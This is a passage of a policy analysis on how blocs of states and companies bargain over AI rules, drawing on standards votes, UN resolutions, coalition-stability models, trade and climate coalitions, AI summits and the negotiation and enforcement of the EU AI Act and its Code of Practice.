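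Losing a vote also matters more in CEN and CENELEC than in ISO. Members of CEN and CENELEC must adopt the resulting standard nationally and withdraw any conflicting national standard, even if they voted against it, whereas ISO members can ignore a standard they voted against. Some of these European standards will also give systems that meet them a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, normally approves technical recommendations by consensus. If a recommendation has regulatory or policy implications, a single member state can block it by objecting at the deciding meeting. This resembles the last row of the table, where everyone already has a veto and A and B lose by merging. A bloc can still be useful in practice, since a government may be reluctant to hold up a recommendation alone but willing to do so with ten others.

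### Do votes decide standards?

One well-known fight over a vote in ISO and IEC concerned wireless security. China had planned to require its own method, WAPI, in wireless equipment sold in the country, but shelved the plan in 2004 after American objections. It then proposed WAPI as an international standard, competing with 802.11i from the IEEE, a professional association of engineers based in the United States. In March 2006 the national bodies approved 802.11i and rejected WAPI. China's standards body appealed and accused WAPI's opponents of unfair tactics, but the result stood.

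The vote against WAPI is weak evidence that a bloc decided the outcome, because national bodies could have reached the same conclusion without coordinating. Manufacturers had already built products around 802.11i, and WAPI's encryption algorithm had been secret until shortly before the ballot. The case does suggest that a very large home market is not enough to win when every country has one vote. That market still gave China some leverage afterwards, since Chinese regulators later approved phones with wireless networking only if they also supported WAPI.

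*The New Global Rulers* (2011), by Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, provides broader evidence from surveys of companies about who gets their way in international standard-setting. European companies did better than American ones in ISO and IEC, which the book attributes largely to how countries organise standards work at home. European companies typically worked through one national body closely tied to the international ones, so they heard about proposals early and presented a single position. The American system was divided among many competing organisations.

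Europe also has far more votes than the United States, which makes it hard to tell how much of its influence comes from good organisation and how much from numbers. Büthe and Mattli's surveys predate SC 42, where Americans hold the chair and the secretariat. Still, their explanation is useful to a bloc of middle powers, because learning about a proposal two years early may help them more than a few extra votes at the end.

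Much of the recent argument is about China. Tripathi's master's thesis, *Geopolitics of AI Standardisation and its Impact on Fundamental Rights* (2025), describes China sending large delegations and placing officials in important committee posts. It also repeats an allegation that China lobbies developing countries to vote for its proposals at the ITU, sometimes alongside technology deals under its Belt and Road infrastructure programme. If one objection can stop a recommendation, these votes can't push it through, but they may help elect officials or get an item onto the agenda.

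The evidence for coordinated voting is thin. Tripathi's thesis relies on public documents, without interviews with delegates, and many of the negotiations take place in private. Even a record of several countries voting the same way wouldn't prove coordination, because it wouldn't show how they would have voted without the lobbying. The thesis also cites earlier research that found experts from rival powers willing to cooperate in technical bodies, even though their governments would not work together on ethical standards for AI.

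Some people argue that drafting and technical staff matter more than votes, and SC 42's procedure supports this fairly strongly. A bloc with 13 votes and no experts could block a bad standard in SC 42 but couldn't write a better one, because a working group chooses the definitions, test conditions and wording before the national bodies vote. Voters can then only accept the text or reject it with comments.

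I think this reply understates how votes affect the drafting. If the project leader knows that 13 members will reject a draft without independent testing, the leader has good reason to include it. The draft may then pass easily, and the tally won't show that a bloc changed the text. Such a threat works best when the bloc also sends an expert who can supply the clause it wants.

### Majority votes at the United Nations

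A large bloc can pass a text more easily in the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote and most resolutions need only a simple majority of those voting for or against. But the Assembly's resolutions on AI are recommendations, which governments can ignore.

The Assembly adopted its first AI resolutions without a contest. It adopted one on safe and trustworthy AI by consensus in March 2024, according to the news agency report reproduced by Wang (2026) in *联合国大会通过首个有关人工智能的决议*. That July, it adopted a Chinese resolution on international cooperation and on helping developing countries use AI. 140 countries supported that resolution, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026).

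A dispute later in 2024, over a resolution on information technology for development, shows what a majority can do at the drafting stage. The EU wanted to restore references to international law that negotiators had removed. The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters and includes every UN member, rejected the EU's amendment by 100 votes to 66, according to the UN's *Second Committee Approves 15 Resolutions, Including on Achieving Gender Equality*. An American amendment lost by 107 to 57. The committee then approved the resolution without a vote, so the final decision did not reflect the disagreement. In SC 42, the same share of votes, 57 out of 164, would have been enough to block a draft standard.

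In 2025 the Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses research on AI's opportunities and risks and reports every year. When the Secretary-General's 40 candidates for the panel came up for approval in February 2026, the United States objected to the panel and requested a recorded vote. According to the UN (2026), 117 states voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote.

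The United States opposed the U.N. panel on AI, and its delegate said that AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". AP (2026) reported that US allies in Europe and Asia nevertheless voted for the panel, as did Russia and China. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to the Russian expert. Under majority rule, the United States could only record its opposition. Its position was stronger on the substance, because the panel can review evidence but can't make an American company hand over a model for testing.

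The 117 were not a lasting bloc. In November 2026, Russia proposed a resolution on supporting the panel and the UN's related dialogue on AI governance. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The Second Committee approved the resolution by 79 to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, citing a UN press release, while the Russian reports give 42.

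Brazil, Egypt, India, Iran, Qatar and China were among the states in favour of the resolution, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026). Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay voted against it, and the United States and the EU also objected. Norway and the EU had publicly welcomed the panel in February, so support for an institution in one vote did not reliably predict support in the next.

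The two sides describe their disagreement differently. Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, told Russian media that Western countries resisted the passages on sharing technology and on preventing a few companies and states from monopolising AI (CNews, *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ*, 2026). EconoTimes describes mostly different objections. The EU said the text tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive talks had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its concerns mainly procedural, and the United States said the draft favoured particular technologies.

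Developing countries weren't united either. Mexico voted in favour but wanted the Assembly to respect the mandates it had already given the panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained because no money had been secured for poorer countries to take part in the next round of the dialogue. The full Assembly is due to vote on the resolution in December. A result of 79 to 57 would be enough there, but it would fail both tests in SC 42, because 58% in favour is too low and 42% against is too high.

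## What keeps members in line

A bloc's bargaining power is useful only if its members stay together until the talks end. In the earlier example, P could try to split a bloc of three states by offering one of them more than its share. Economists who study cartels have a standard test for whether such a group will stay together.

### When a bloc is stable

*On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) analyses a cartel that sets the market price while its competitors sell as much as they like at that price. The competitors benefit disproportionately because they get the high price without restricting their own sales. Even so, some size of cartel is always stable if the number of firms is finite and they all have the same costs.

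Stability has two parts. Let M(k) be what each member gets from a bloc of k members, and N(k) what each outsider gets.

- Internal stability means that no member gains by leaving: M(k) ≥ N(k − 1).
- External stability means that no outsider gains by joining: N(k) ≥ M(k + 1).

Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) studies treaties that protect something every country shares, such as the ozone layer. In one version of the model, the countries that sign decide together what to do, and each of the others decides on its own.

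Suppose 20 states could each require thorough testing of frontier models. Testing costs a state 10 and is worth 3 to every state, itself included, because a dangerous model can do harm across borders. No state will test alone, since it would spend 10 to get 3. If only the k members of a bloc test, each member's net benefit is M(k) = 3k − 10 and each non-member's is N(k) = 3k.

| Members | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets |
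|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (testing would give −1, so they don't test) | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 12 |
| 20 | 50 | 57 |

The bloc of four is stable. If one member left, the other three would each spend 10 to get 9, so they would stop testing and the leaver would get nothing. In a bloc of five, a member can leave knowing that the other four will keep testing, because each of them still gains 2 after costs. The leaver then gets 12 without spending anything, instead of a net 5. A fifth state stays outside the bloc of four for the same reason. The four could threaten to stop testing unless it joined, but each would lose 2 by doing so, and Barrett's model excludes threats that countries would rather not carry out.

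If four states test, the total gain is 200, compared with 1,000 if all 20 do. Barrett finds that a treaty can hold nearly 200 countries together only if the total gain from cooperating is small. In this example, if each state's testing were worth only 0.6 to every state, testing would be worthwhile only once 17 states joined. The stable bloc would then have 17 of the 20 states, but the total gain if all 20 tested would be only 40.

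This result depends on members not looking far ahead. In a bloc of eight, each member gets 14, and a member that expects the other seven to stay expects to get 21 by leaving. If it expects others to follow until only four remain, it expects to end up with 12, so it does better to stay. The fear of starting a collapse can therefore hold a larger bloc together, at least until another member leaves and sets one off.

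### Benefits for members only

A bloc can also offer its members a benefit that outsiders can't have. A state that stays out of a large bloc saves 10 but loses the 3 that its own testing would have brought it, a net gain of 7. If the members' benefit is worth more than 7, every state will join. With a benefit of 8, each of the 20 members gets 58, compared with the 57 it would get outside.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade between members and non-members. Nearly every country has joined. Barrett notes that the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had no such mechanism. The United States never ratified it, and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011. The trade measures probably don't explain the whole difference, because replacing a few families of chemicals was much cheaper than replacing fossil fuels.

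In AI, the benefit could be early access to new models for testing, a supply of chips, or confidential warnings about security flaws. It could also be mutual recognition, under which a developer that passes a test in one member state can sell in all the others without repeating it. Mutual recognition becomes more valuable as the bloc grows. A public repository of risk assessments, like the one the Paris Call signatories plan, can't keep members in line this way because outsiders can read it too.

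Keeping a benefit from outsiders can defeat the purpose of a safety bloc. If members don't warn a neighbouring country about a dangerous model, an attack there could still affect them. A bloc can more easily reserve recognition of test results and access to computing power for its members without making anyone less safe.

### Other influences on discipline

Members with similar preferences give up less to reach a common position. Where preferences differ, a bloc can link issues so that each member gets something from the package. But the package can be hard to change. Narlikar and Tussie (2003), in *Bargaining Together in Cancun*, point out that every demand in it matters to at least one member, so the bloc has trouble offering any concession. Linked issues also give outsiders more places to apply pressure.

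Side payments are money, access or other benefits that a bloc gives a member so that it stays. In the testing example, the four members could each pay a fifth state 2, or 8 in total, to join. The fifth would get 13 instead of 12, and the four would get 3 each instead of 2. But each of the four could now get 12 by leaving, so the payments work only if the states that pay have some other reason to stay.

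Outsiders can also reward members for leaving. Each member of the stable bloc of four gets only 2, so an outsider can break up the whole bloc by offering one member 3. Narlikar and Tussie describe a domino effect, in which one visible defection makes the other members afraid of being left alone. Ismail, a South African trade diplomat, describes a more cynical possibility, in which countries join a coalition so that an outsider will reward them for leaving, and the last loyal member loses out.

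In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht raises a similar objection to a plan by two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, for middle powers to pressure the United States over AI development. Leicht argues that the plan offers "great rewards for defection" and would have governments use scarce leverage on a benefit for the whole world. In the example's terms, each government would give up 10 to get 3.

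Domestic politics can strengthen or weaken bloc discipline. A government that has promised its voters independent testing will find it embarrassing to give that up in exchange for a data centre, but the next government may have made no such promise. Negotiators can refuse an offer more easily if they have a binding mandate, meaning instructions they can't depart from on their own authority. The mandate protects them less if the other side can directly contact the people who issued it.

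Finally, members need to see whether the others are complying. Suppose membership is worth 9 to each member, skipping the tests gains a member 7, and the bloc expels any member it catches. The threat of expulsion then deters cheating only if the bloc catches more than 7/9 of offenders, or about 78%. That would be difficult if each government kept its test results secret. It is easier to check whether a country has a law requiring tests than to check how good its tests are.

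### The Like-Minded Group at Doha

Most of these influences affected the Like-Minded Group, a coalition of developing countries in the World Trade Organization (WTO). Patel (2007) dates the group to 1996. By the WTO's Doha ministerial conference in November 2001, it had 14 countries, including two observers. India led the group, and its members included Pakistan, Malaysia, Indonesia, Tanzania and Zimbabwe.

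The group wanted to correct what it saw as imbalances in existing trade agreements. It opposed negotiations on four new subjects: investment, competition policy, government procurement and trade facilitation. Since the WTO decides by consensus, any member could in theory have blocked the negotiations.

*The strict distributive strategy for a bargaining coalition* (Odell, 2006) describes the group as demanding concessions from richer countries and denying them any gain until they granted those concessions. Narlikar and Tussie think this approach encourages opponents to divide a coalition, because they would concede less in a few separate deals than by meeting its demands.

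The most detailed account of what happened is *Power Politics in the WTO* (Kwa, 2003), which draws on nearly 30 interviews, mostly with anonymous delegates from developing countries. The advocacy group Focus on the Global South published it, and it openly favors those countries.

| Country | What it did | What others offered or gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Softened its opposition on instructions from its president | A US aid package, which Washington put at over $1 billion; the EU also removed tariffs on clothing and raised textile quotas by 15% |
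| Malaysia | Went quiet, then urged African states to accept the deal | Unclear |
| Indonesia | Made an agreement with Japan the week before Doha | Japanese investment, if it accepted an investment agreement at the conference |
| Tanzania | Arrived opposing the new subjects, then expressed a "sense of happiness" with the result | About $3 billion in debt relief, a week after the conference |

The evidence that these benefits bought votes is stronger for some countries than for others. It is clearest for Indonesia, where Kwa describes an explicit condition. The American package rewarded Pakistan for its support in Afghanistan after the attacks of 11 September, and Pakistani sources thought it might be worth only $146 million a year for three years. Tanzania had entered the debt-relief programme before Doha, so the timing could be a coincidence.

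Linked issues also worked against the group. Many African countries needed a WTO waiver to keep their preferential access to the EU market. Zimbabwe's ambassador told Kwa that their opponents had made the waiver depend on progress in the negotiations.

India held out longest. On the night of 13 November, Britain's prime minister, Tony Blair, called India's prime minister, Atal Behari Vajpayee, and said he believed that 142 of the 143 countries had agreed. Vajpayee replied that many developing countries were still opposed and that his commerce minister had to follow a cabinet brief. That mandate helped India resist, and Vajpayee knew enough about other countries' positions to dispute Blair's count.

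Others had less information. Only 23 delegations took part in the final overnight meeting, while many of India's sympathisers waited outside or had gone to bed. When the African, Caribbean and Pacific countries and the poorest WTO members met the next day, several objected to what their representatives had accepted. Tanzania's minister answered that the group had given those representatives a mandate and should therefore accept the result, so the mandate ended up restraining the members more than their negotiators.

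The conference launched a new round of negotiations. The group won non-binding promises on its complaints about existing agreements. India also obtained a statement from the conference chair that talks on the four new subjects would need explicit consensus at the next conference. Odell concludes that the group suffered a major loss, made relatively small gains and helped to delay another serious loss. A separate coalition on patents and public health, which mixed its demands with some concessions, gained more.

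Two years later in Cancún, the G22, a coalition on farm trade, held together against most predictions. Brazil and Argentina wanted to export more, while India wanted to protect its small farmers, but they agreed on a text that demanded deep cuts from rich countries and less from poorer ones. According to Narlikar and Tussie, the United States reportedly offered Central American members import quotas and threatened to slow regional integration. The group survived largely because Brazil, China and India showed no sign of splitting, which gave smaller members less reason to fear isolation.

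The Cancún conference ended without an agreement, so the G22 did not win its demands despite this discipline. The immediate cause of the failure was a dispute over the same new subjects that India had delayed at Doha. Over the following months, several Latin American members that wanted trade deals with the United States, including Colombia, Costa Rica and Peru, left the G22.

### Island states at Copenhagen

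Members of the Alliance of Small Island States had more in common than those of either trade coalition, since rising seas threaten them all. At the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, the alliance wanted governments to limit warming to 1.5°C. The United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa instead negotiated an accord with a 2°C goal. The accord included nearly $30 billion for developing countries over three years and a target of $100 billion a year by 2020, with priority for the most vulnerable. It also included a review by 2015 that would consider 1.5°C.

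The Maldives urged other countries to accept the 2009 Copenhagen climate accord. Tuvalu refused, and its negotiator compared the funding on offer to thirty pieces of silver. Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan and others also objected, so the conference took note of the text instead of adopting it. The Maldives may have wanted the money, or may have thought a weak agreement was better than none. The island states had agreed on their goal but not on how to respond to a worse offer.

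Countries that refused the accord also faced penalties. In 2010, the United States confirmed that it had denied climate aid to Bolivia and Ecuador because they opposed the accord. The islands kept pressing for a 1.5°C limit, and the 2015 Paris Agreement committed countries to pursue efforts towards it. By then the islands had wider support, including from the EU and the United States, so it is hard to say how much their persistence achieved.

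### Signatures at the AI summits

The AI summits have tested discipline much less, because their declarations commit governments to very little. If testing cost each state 2 instead of 10 in the earlier example, every state would do it even without a bloc. Barrett quotes an argument by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom that states comply with most treaties because they avoid deep cooperation that would need enforcement. The summit texts fit that argument well.

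| Summit | Support for the main text | Content on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Recognised possible catastrophic harm and supported a shared scientific assessment |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU signed the ministerial statement; China did not | Planned work on thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India; the United States and the UK refused | Concentrated on inclusion and sustainability, with little new on frontier risks |
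| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States, the UK and China | Concentrated on access and development, with voluntary cooperation on trustworthy AI |

The Seoul and New Delhi declarations suggest that wide support required weaker content. The Seoul text went further than Bletchley's on thresholds but lost China's signature, while the New Delhi declaration had the most support and called for little on frontier safety. The Paris declaration doesn't fit this pattern, because its weak safety content helped to lose Britain's signature. The British government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security.

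The United States had different concerns. In Paris, Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. More detail on security might therefore have persuaded the United Kingdom but not the United States. The United States had supported the Bletchley and Seoul texts under President Biden, so its refusal to sign in Paris more likely came from domestic politics than from an outside offer.

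The hosts also had different aims. Britain organised Bletchley around the risks of frontier AI, whereas France and India wanted to discuss investment, public benefits and access. Those priorities could have led to texts with less about safety even if France and India had invited only a few close allies. Four summits that differed in so many ways are weak evidence of a trade-off between broad participation and substantive safety texts.

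The most demanding promises at Seoul came from 16 companies, which agreed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Outsiders could easily check whether each company had met the deadline, and some had not. The governments' declarations contained few duties that outsiders could check this way.

### The case for hedging

Some states may do better by not committing to any bloc. Suppose a government has to choose between two testing standards before it knows which will prevail. Picking the wrong one and switching later costs 6, and waiting costs 2 in lost trade. If both standards are equally likely to win, choosing now has an expected cost of 3, so the government should wait. It should choose once one standard has more than a two-in-three chance of winning.

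In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) argues that South Korea, Singapore and India gain influence from this kind of flexibility. Tran calls them "technological swing states", middle powers with enough technical capacity to matter to both Washington and Beijing. Because outsiders can't easily verify what an AI model does or will do, Tran thinks states with trusted auditing and certification can act as intermediaries between rival systems.

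South Korea provides the most concrete evidence. More than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, but it also depends on its alliance with the United States. When American export controls threatened Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China, Seoul obtained exemptions that let the companies keep supplying those factories with American equipment without a separate licence each time. According to Tran, this allowed more time for large investment decisions, and Washington had reason to be lenient because too much pressure could have pushed Seoul towards Beijing.

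The exemptions could have had other causes. The United States had its own reasons to avoid disrupting the supply of memory chips, and South Korea was already an ally. The exemptions were also insecure, as Washington announced in August 2025 that it would withdraw them and later moved to annual approvals.

Singapore makes commitments one issue at a time, working with the United States, China and the EU on different subjects. Its 2019 framework for AI governance draws on several international sets of principles. Tran argues that Singapore loses less by changing partners than South Korea does, because its strengths are in data services and regulation rather than chip factories. India works with the United States, Japan and Australia in the Quad while also presenting itself as a voice for developing countries. Tran credits India with using the 2023 G20 summit to shift discussion of AI towards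 development and inclusion. India also broke with Washington and Tokyo in the November 2026 UN vote on AI.

These cases show that the three states deal with several sides and have some influence, but not that hedging produced that influence. Singapore would be a major data hub and India a very large country even if each had chosen one side. Tran does not claim that the strategies were always deliberate or that a central position leads directly to leverage. A comparison with a similar state that had committed to one side earlier would be better evidence.

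Hedging also makes discipline harder for everyone else. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* adds the condition that, where rival coalitions exist, no member of one should want to switch to the other. In AI, governments often don't need to switch, because they can join several groups at once. South Korea, for example, belongs to both the evaluation network and Pax Silica. This causes it few problems while the groups ask for different things, but the State Department's draft letter on "duplicative initiatives" would make some governments choose.

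## How the European Union uses access to its market

A member of the European Union can join whatever international groups it likes, but it has less room to hedge over AI rules because it can't offer a developer easier terms than other members do. The AI Act applies directly in all 27 states, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for general-purpose models. If one government told a developer to skip a required evaluation, the Commission would still require it. In the earlier example, a state gained by leaving a bloc of five and letting the other four do the testing. An EU government could do that only by leaving the Union, and its companies would then lose their free access to the single market.

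The members were much less united before the law existed. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of the most general models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha respectively. Governments pass a law like this one if at least 15 of the 27 support it and together represent at least 65% of the EU's population. The three objectors had about 47% of the population, more than the 35% needed to block the law, but blocking also requires at least four states. The European Parliament insisted on binding rules and reached a deal with the governments that December. All 27 governments endorsed the text in February 2024.

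### What the Act asks of developers

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who sells a general-purpose model in the EU to document it for regulators and for businesses that build on it, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act relaxes the documentation duties for many open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

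A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that a model will cross it. The developer of the 1.2 × 10²⁵ model in the earlier example would probably have to do so before training finished. It could then argue that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and can change the threshold without a new law, although the Parliament or the member governments can object.

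The Act leaves open most of the practical questions about evaluation, such as who should run the tests and what access testers need. A voluntary Code of Practice answers some of them, but lawyers disagree about what a company gains by following it. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) says that signatories receive a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators must assume they comply unless shown otherwise. A law firm's note, Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), rejects that reading. The Act supports the note's position, because it lets companies use the Code to demonstrate compliance but reserves the presumption for official European standards.

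### Negotiating the Code

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to draft the Code (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025), and nearly 400 organisations took part. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying and relied partly on anonymous insiders, reports in *Coded for Privileged Access* that developers had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups, and that American companies made up nearly half of those invited. It says civil society groups got one workshop, after the third draft, and organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible. Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered developers.

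External evaluation was one of the main disputes. The second draft, from December 2024, expected developers to give outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access to the model and enough time, engineering help and computing budget. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an anonymous paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that this went far beyond existing practice, in which developers admit selected testers under strict conditions. It argued instead for checks after release, such as bug bounties (payments to people who report flaws). The third draft, from March 2025, kept outside assessments, and industry bodies still called them "burdensome", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*.

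The final text, published in July 2025, requires independent evaluators to test a model alongside the developer's own staff, unless the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process or the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. Companies therefore softened the requirement but did not remove it. The exception for a failed search could matter a good deal, since few organisations can test frontier models well.

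They did better on which risks to cover. The second draft separated systemic risks, which developers had to assess, from additional risks that they only had to consider. Google and Microsoft both wanted to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to the optional list, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that their lobby papers said so in identical words. The third draft moved it. The final version names four risks that every signatory must assess:

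- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The identical wording is good evidence that the two companies coordinated, or at least copied from the same source, but weaker evidence that they caused the change. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a fairly simple model can discriminate against job applicants, so the drafters had a legal reason to move the item anyway.

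The US government also objected to the Code through its mission to the EU, which sent the Commission a letter in April 2025, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the US government also pushed to pause implementation of the Act. The Commission published the Code ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May, but the duties for general-purpose models still took effect on schedule in August 2025.

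### Who signed

The companies' main threat was to refuse to sign. One civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without the developers, and that the drafters therefore wanted to give them enough to make them sign. But the threat was limited, because developers who refused would still have to obey the Act, and the Commission could write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by August 2025.

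Developers soon split over whether to sign the Code. OpenAI and Mistral said within two days of publication that they would sign. Meta refused a week later, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Anthropic and Google signed anyway. The European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice* page lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, IBM and Microsoft, but not Meta or the large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. xAI, Elon Musk's company, objected especially to the copyright rules and signed only the safety and security chapter. It must show by other means that it meets the Act's copyright and transparency requirements.

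These companies had lobbied for many of the same changes, but they had not promised to refuse together, so they were not a bloc in the strict sense. Each had a reason to sign separately, because signing gave it a clearer way to satisfy the regulator. Their interests also differed by chapter. A developer that already ran safety tests lost little by accepting the safety chapter, but the copyright chapter could affect the data it needed for its next model. xAI's choice fits this explanation well. Meta's refusal is harder to interpret because the company objected to the whole approach. Most of its competitors had signed, so its refusal no longer threatened the Code.

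### What the Commission can do now

Developers had a year to comply before the European Commission could punish them. During that year, the Commission's AI Office received information from developers and discussed their risk assessments with them, according to the Commission's help desk for the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations, and order a developer to reduce a risk. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict the sale of a model or withdraw the model from the market.

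Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €50 billion, so the maximum fine, at 3%, is €1.5 billion. If it makes €4 billion a year in profit from European customers, it will pay a lot to comply and stay. If it makes only €300 million there, one maximum fine would cost it five years of European profit. It might leave if it were unsure what the Commission would accept, even if complying were cheap. A fine based on worldwide turnover therefore puts the most pressure on developers with small European businesses, which can also leave most easily.

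The Commission needs enough specialists to make these threats believable. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. A small team can enforce rules on a handful of large companies more easily than on thousands of small ones, but the large companies can afford many more evaluators and lawyers than the AI Office can.

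### One negotiator at the Council of Europe

The EU has also negotiated international AI rules as a single party. The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 member states, began work in 2022 on a binding treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reconstructs the talks from documents and seven interviews, including one with a European Commission representative and two with members of the negotiating committee's leadership.

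The Commission spoke for all the EU's member states. It deliberately slowed the talks until those states gave it a mandate in November 2022, and serious negotiation began only the following spring. It then kept the members together by invoking "sincere cooperation", a duty under the EU treaties to support the Union's common position.

The hardest question was whether the treaty should cover private companies. The EU wanted to cover them by default and let states opt out, while the United States, backed by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, wanted to cover them only in states that opted in. Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (2023) pointed out that opting in would be less embarrassing for governments, because none would have to announce that it was exempting its companies from a human rights treaty. By January 2024 the talks were deadlocked, and Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits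 Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reported that the United States and its allies were threatening not to sign.

The final text mostly follows the American position. It covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each state chooses whether to apply the treaty's obligations or address the risks another way, but the Commission won a requirement that states declare their choice. Norway declared that it would apply the obligations to companies, while Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures".

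The United States wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly because governments that abused human rights would then find it harder to join. The EU's members had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act and gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty. The Americans eventually gave way. American negotiators, for their part, had said that domestic law prevented them from accepting binding rules for private companies. So each side won on the issue where its negotiators could plausibly say they had no authority to concede, much as India's cabinet brief had helped it hold out at Doha.

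The EU's unity didn't help it much in negotiating how the treaty would treat companies. The United States had no vote, but it could withhold its signature, which the EU wanted. The EU also had the AI Act, which would apply to European companies whatever the treaty said. A good fallback like this usually strengthens a negotiator, but it also gave the EU less reason to fight for a strict text.

So far, the concession has achieved little. The United States signed in September 2024, but Hoxtell considers ratification under President Trump highly unlikely. In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from members of the Council of Europe. The EU's choice to act as a bloc has slowed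 this process, because its ratification counts once, while separate ratifications by its members could have brought the treaty into force.

However, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) sets out a plan to seek 27 votes for the EU, rather than one, in the body that will oversee the treaty. If all 21 signatories ratified and the others had one vote each, the EU would have 27 of 47 votes and could win any simple majority alone. With a single vote, it would have one of 21. The other parties have good reason to resist, and they must agree to the voting rules by consensus. If they refuse, the Commission should propose that the member states join the treaty alongside the EU. The member states would then coordinate but keep separate seats, which is the remedy for Harsanyi's paradox described earlier.

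### Late standards and postponed duties

The AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, depend on technical standards. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write them, and they gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. After they publish a standard, the Commission checks whether it reflects the law. If it does, the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal, and companies that follow it get the presumption of conformity, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

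JTC 21 was due to finish in August 2025, but according to Smith, the date slipped to 2026. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures. A draft that passed its first ballot, the Enquiry, could be published without the usual second vote, and any comments would be held for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called the measure exceptional and temporary. A smaller group would also finish the most delayed drafts. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. Larger countries have more votes in CEN, but under the emergency procedure they too had only one chance to vote down a draft instead of two.

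The first standard, EN 18286, covers companies' quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it began to give a presumption of conformity on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August, so companies would have had to comply for ten weeks before even this standard gave them that presumption. The other standards would have come later.

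The EU avoided that with an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. It postponed most high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and postponed those for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late standards as one reason for the change, along with member states' delays in setting up their authorities and systems for checking compliance.

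American pressure could also explain the delay. In February 2025, the month of Vance's speech in Paris, the Trump administration threatened tariffs in response to European taxes and fines on American technology companies. The US mission's letter on the Code followed in April. But pressure also came from inside Europe. Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in June 2025, and in July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year delay.

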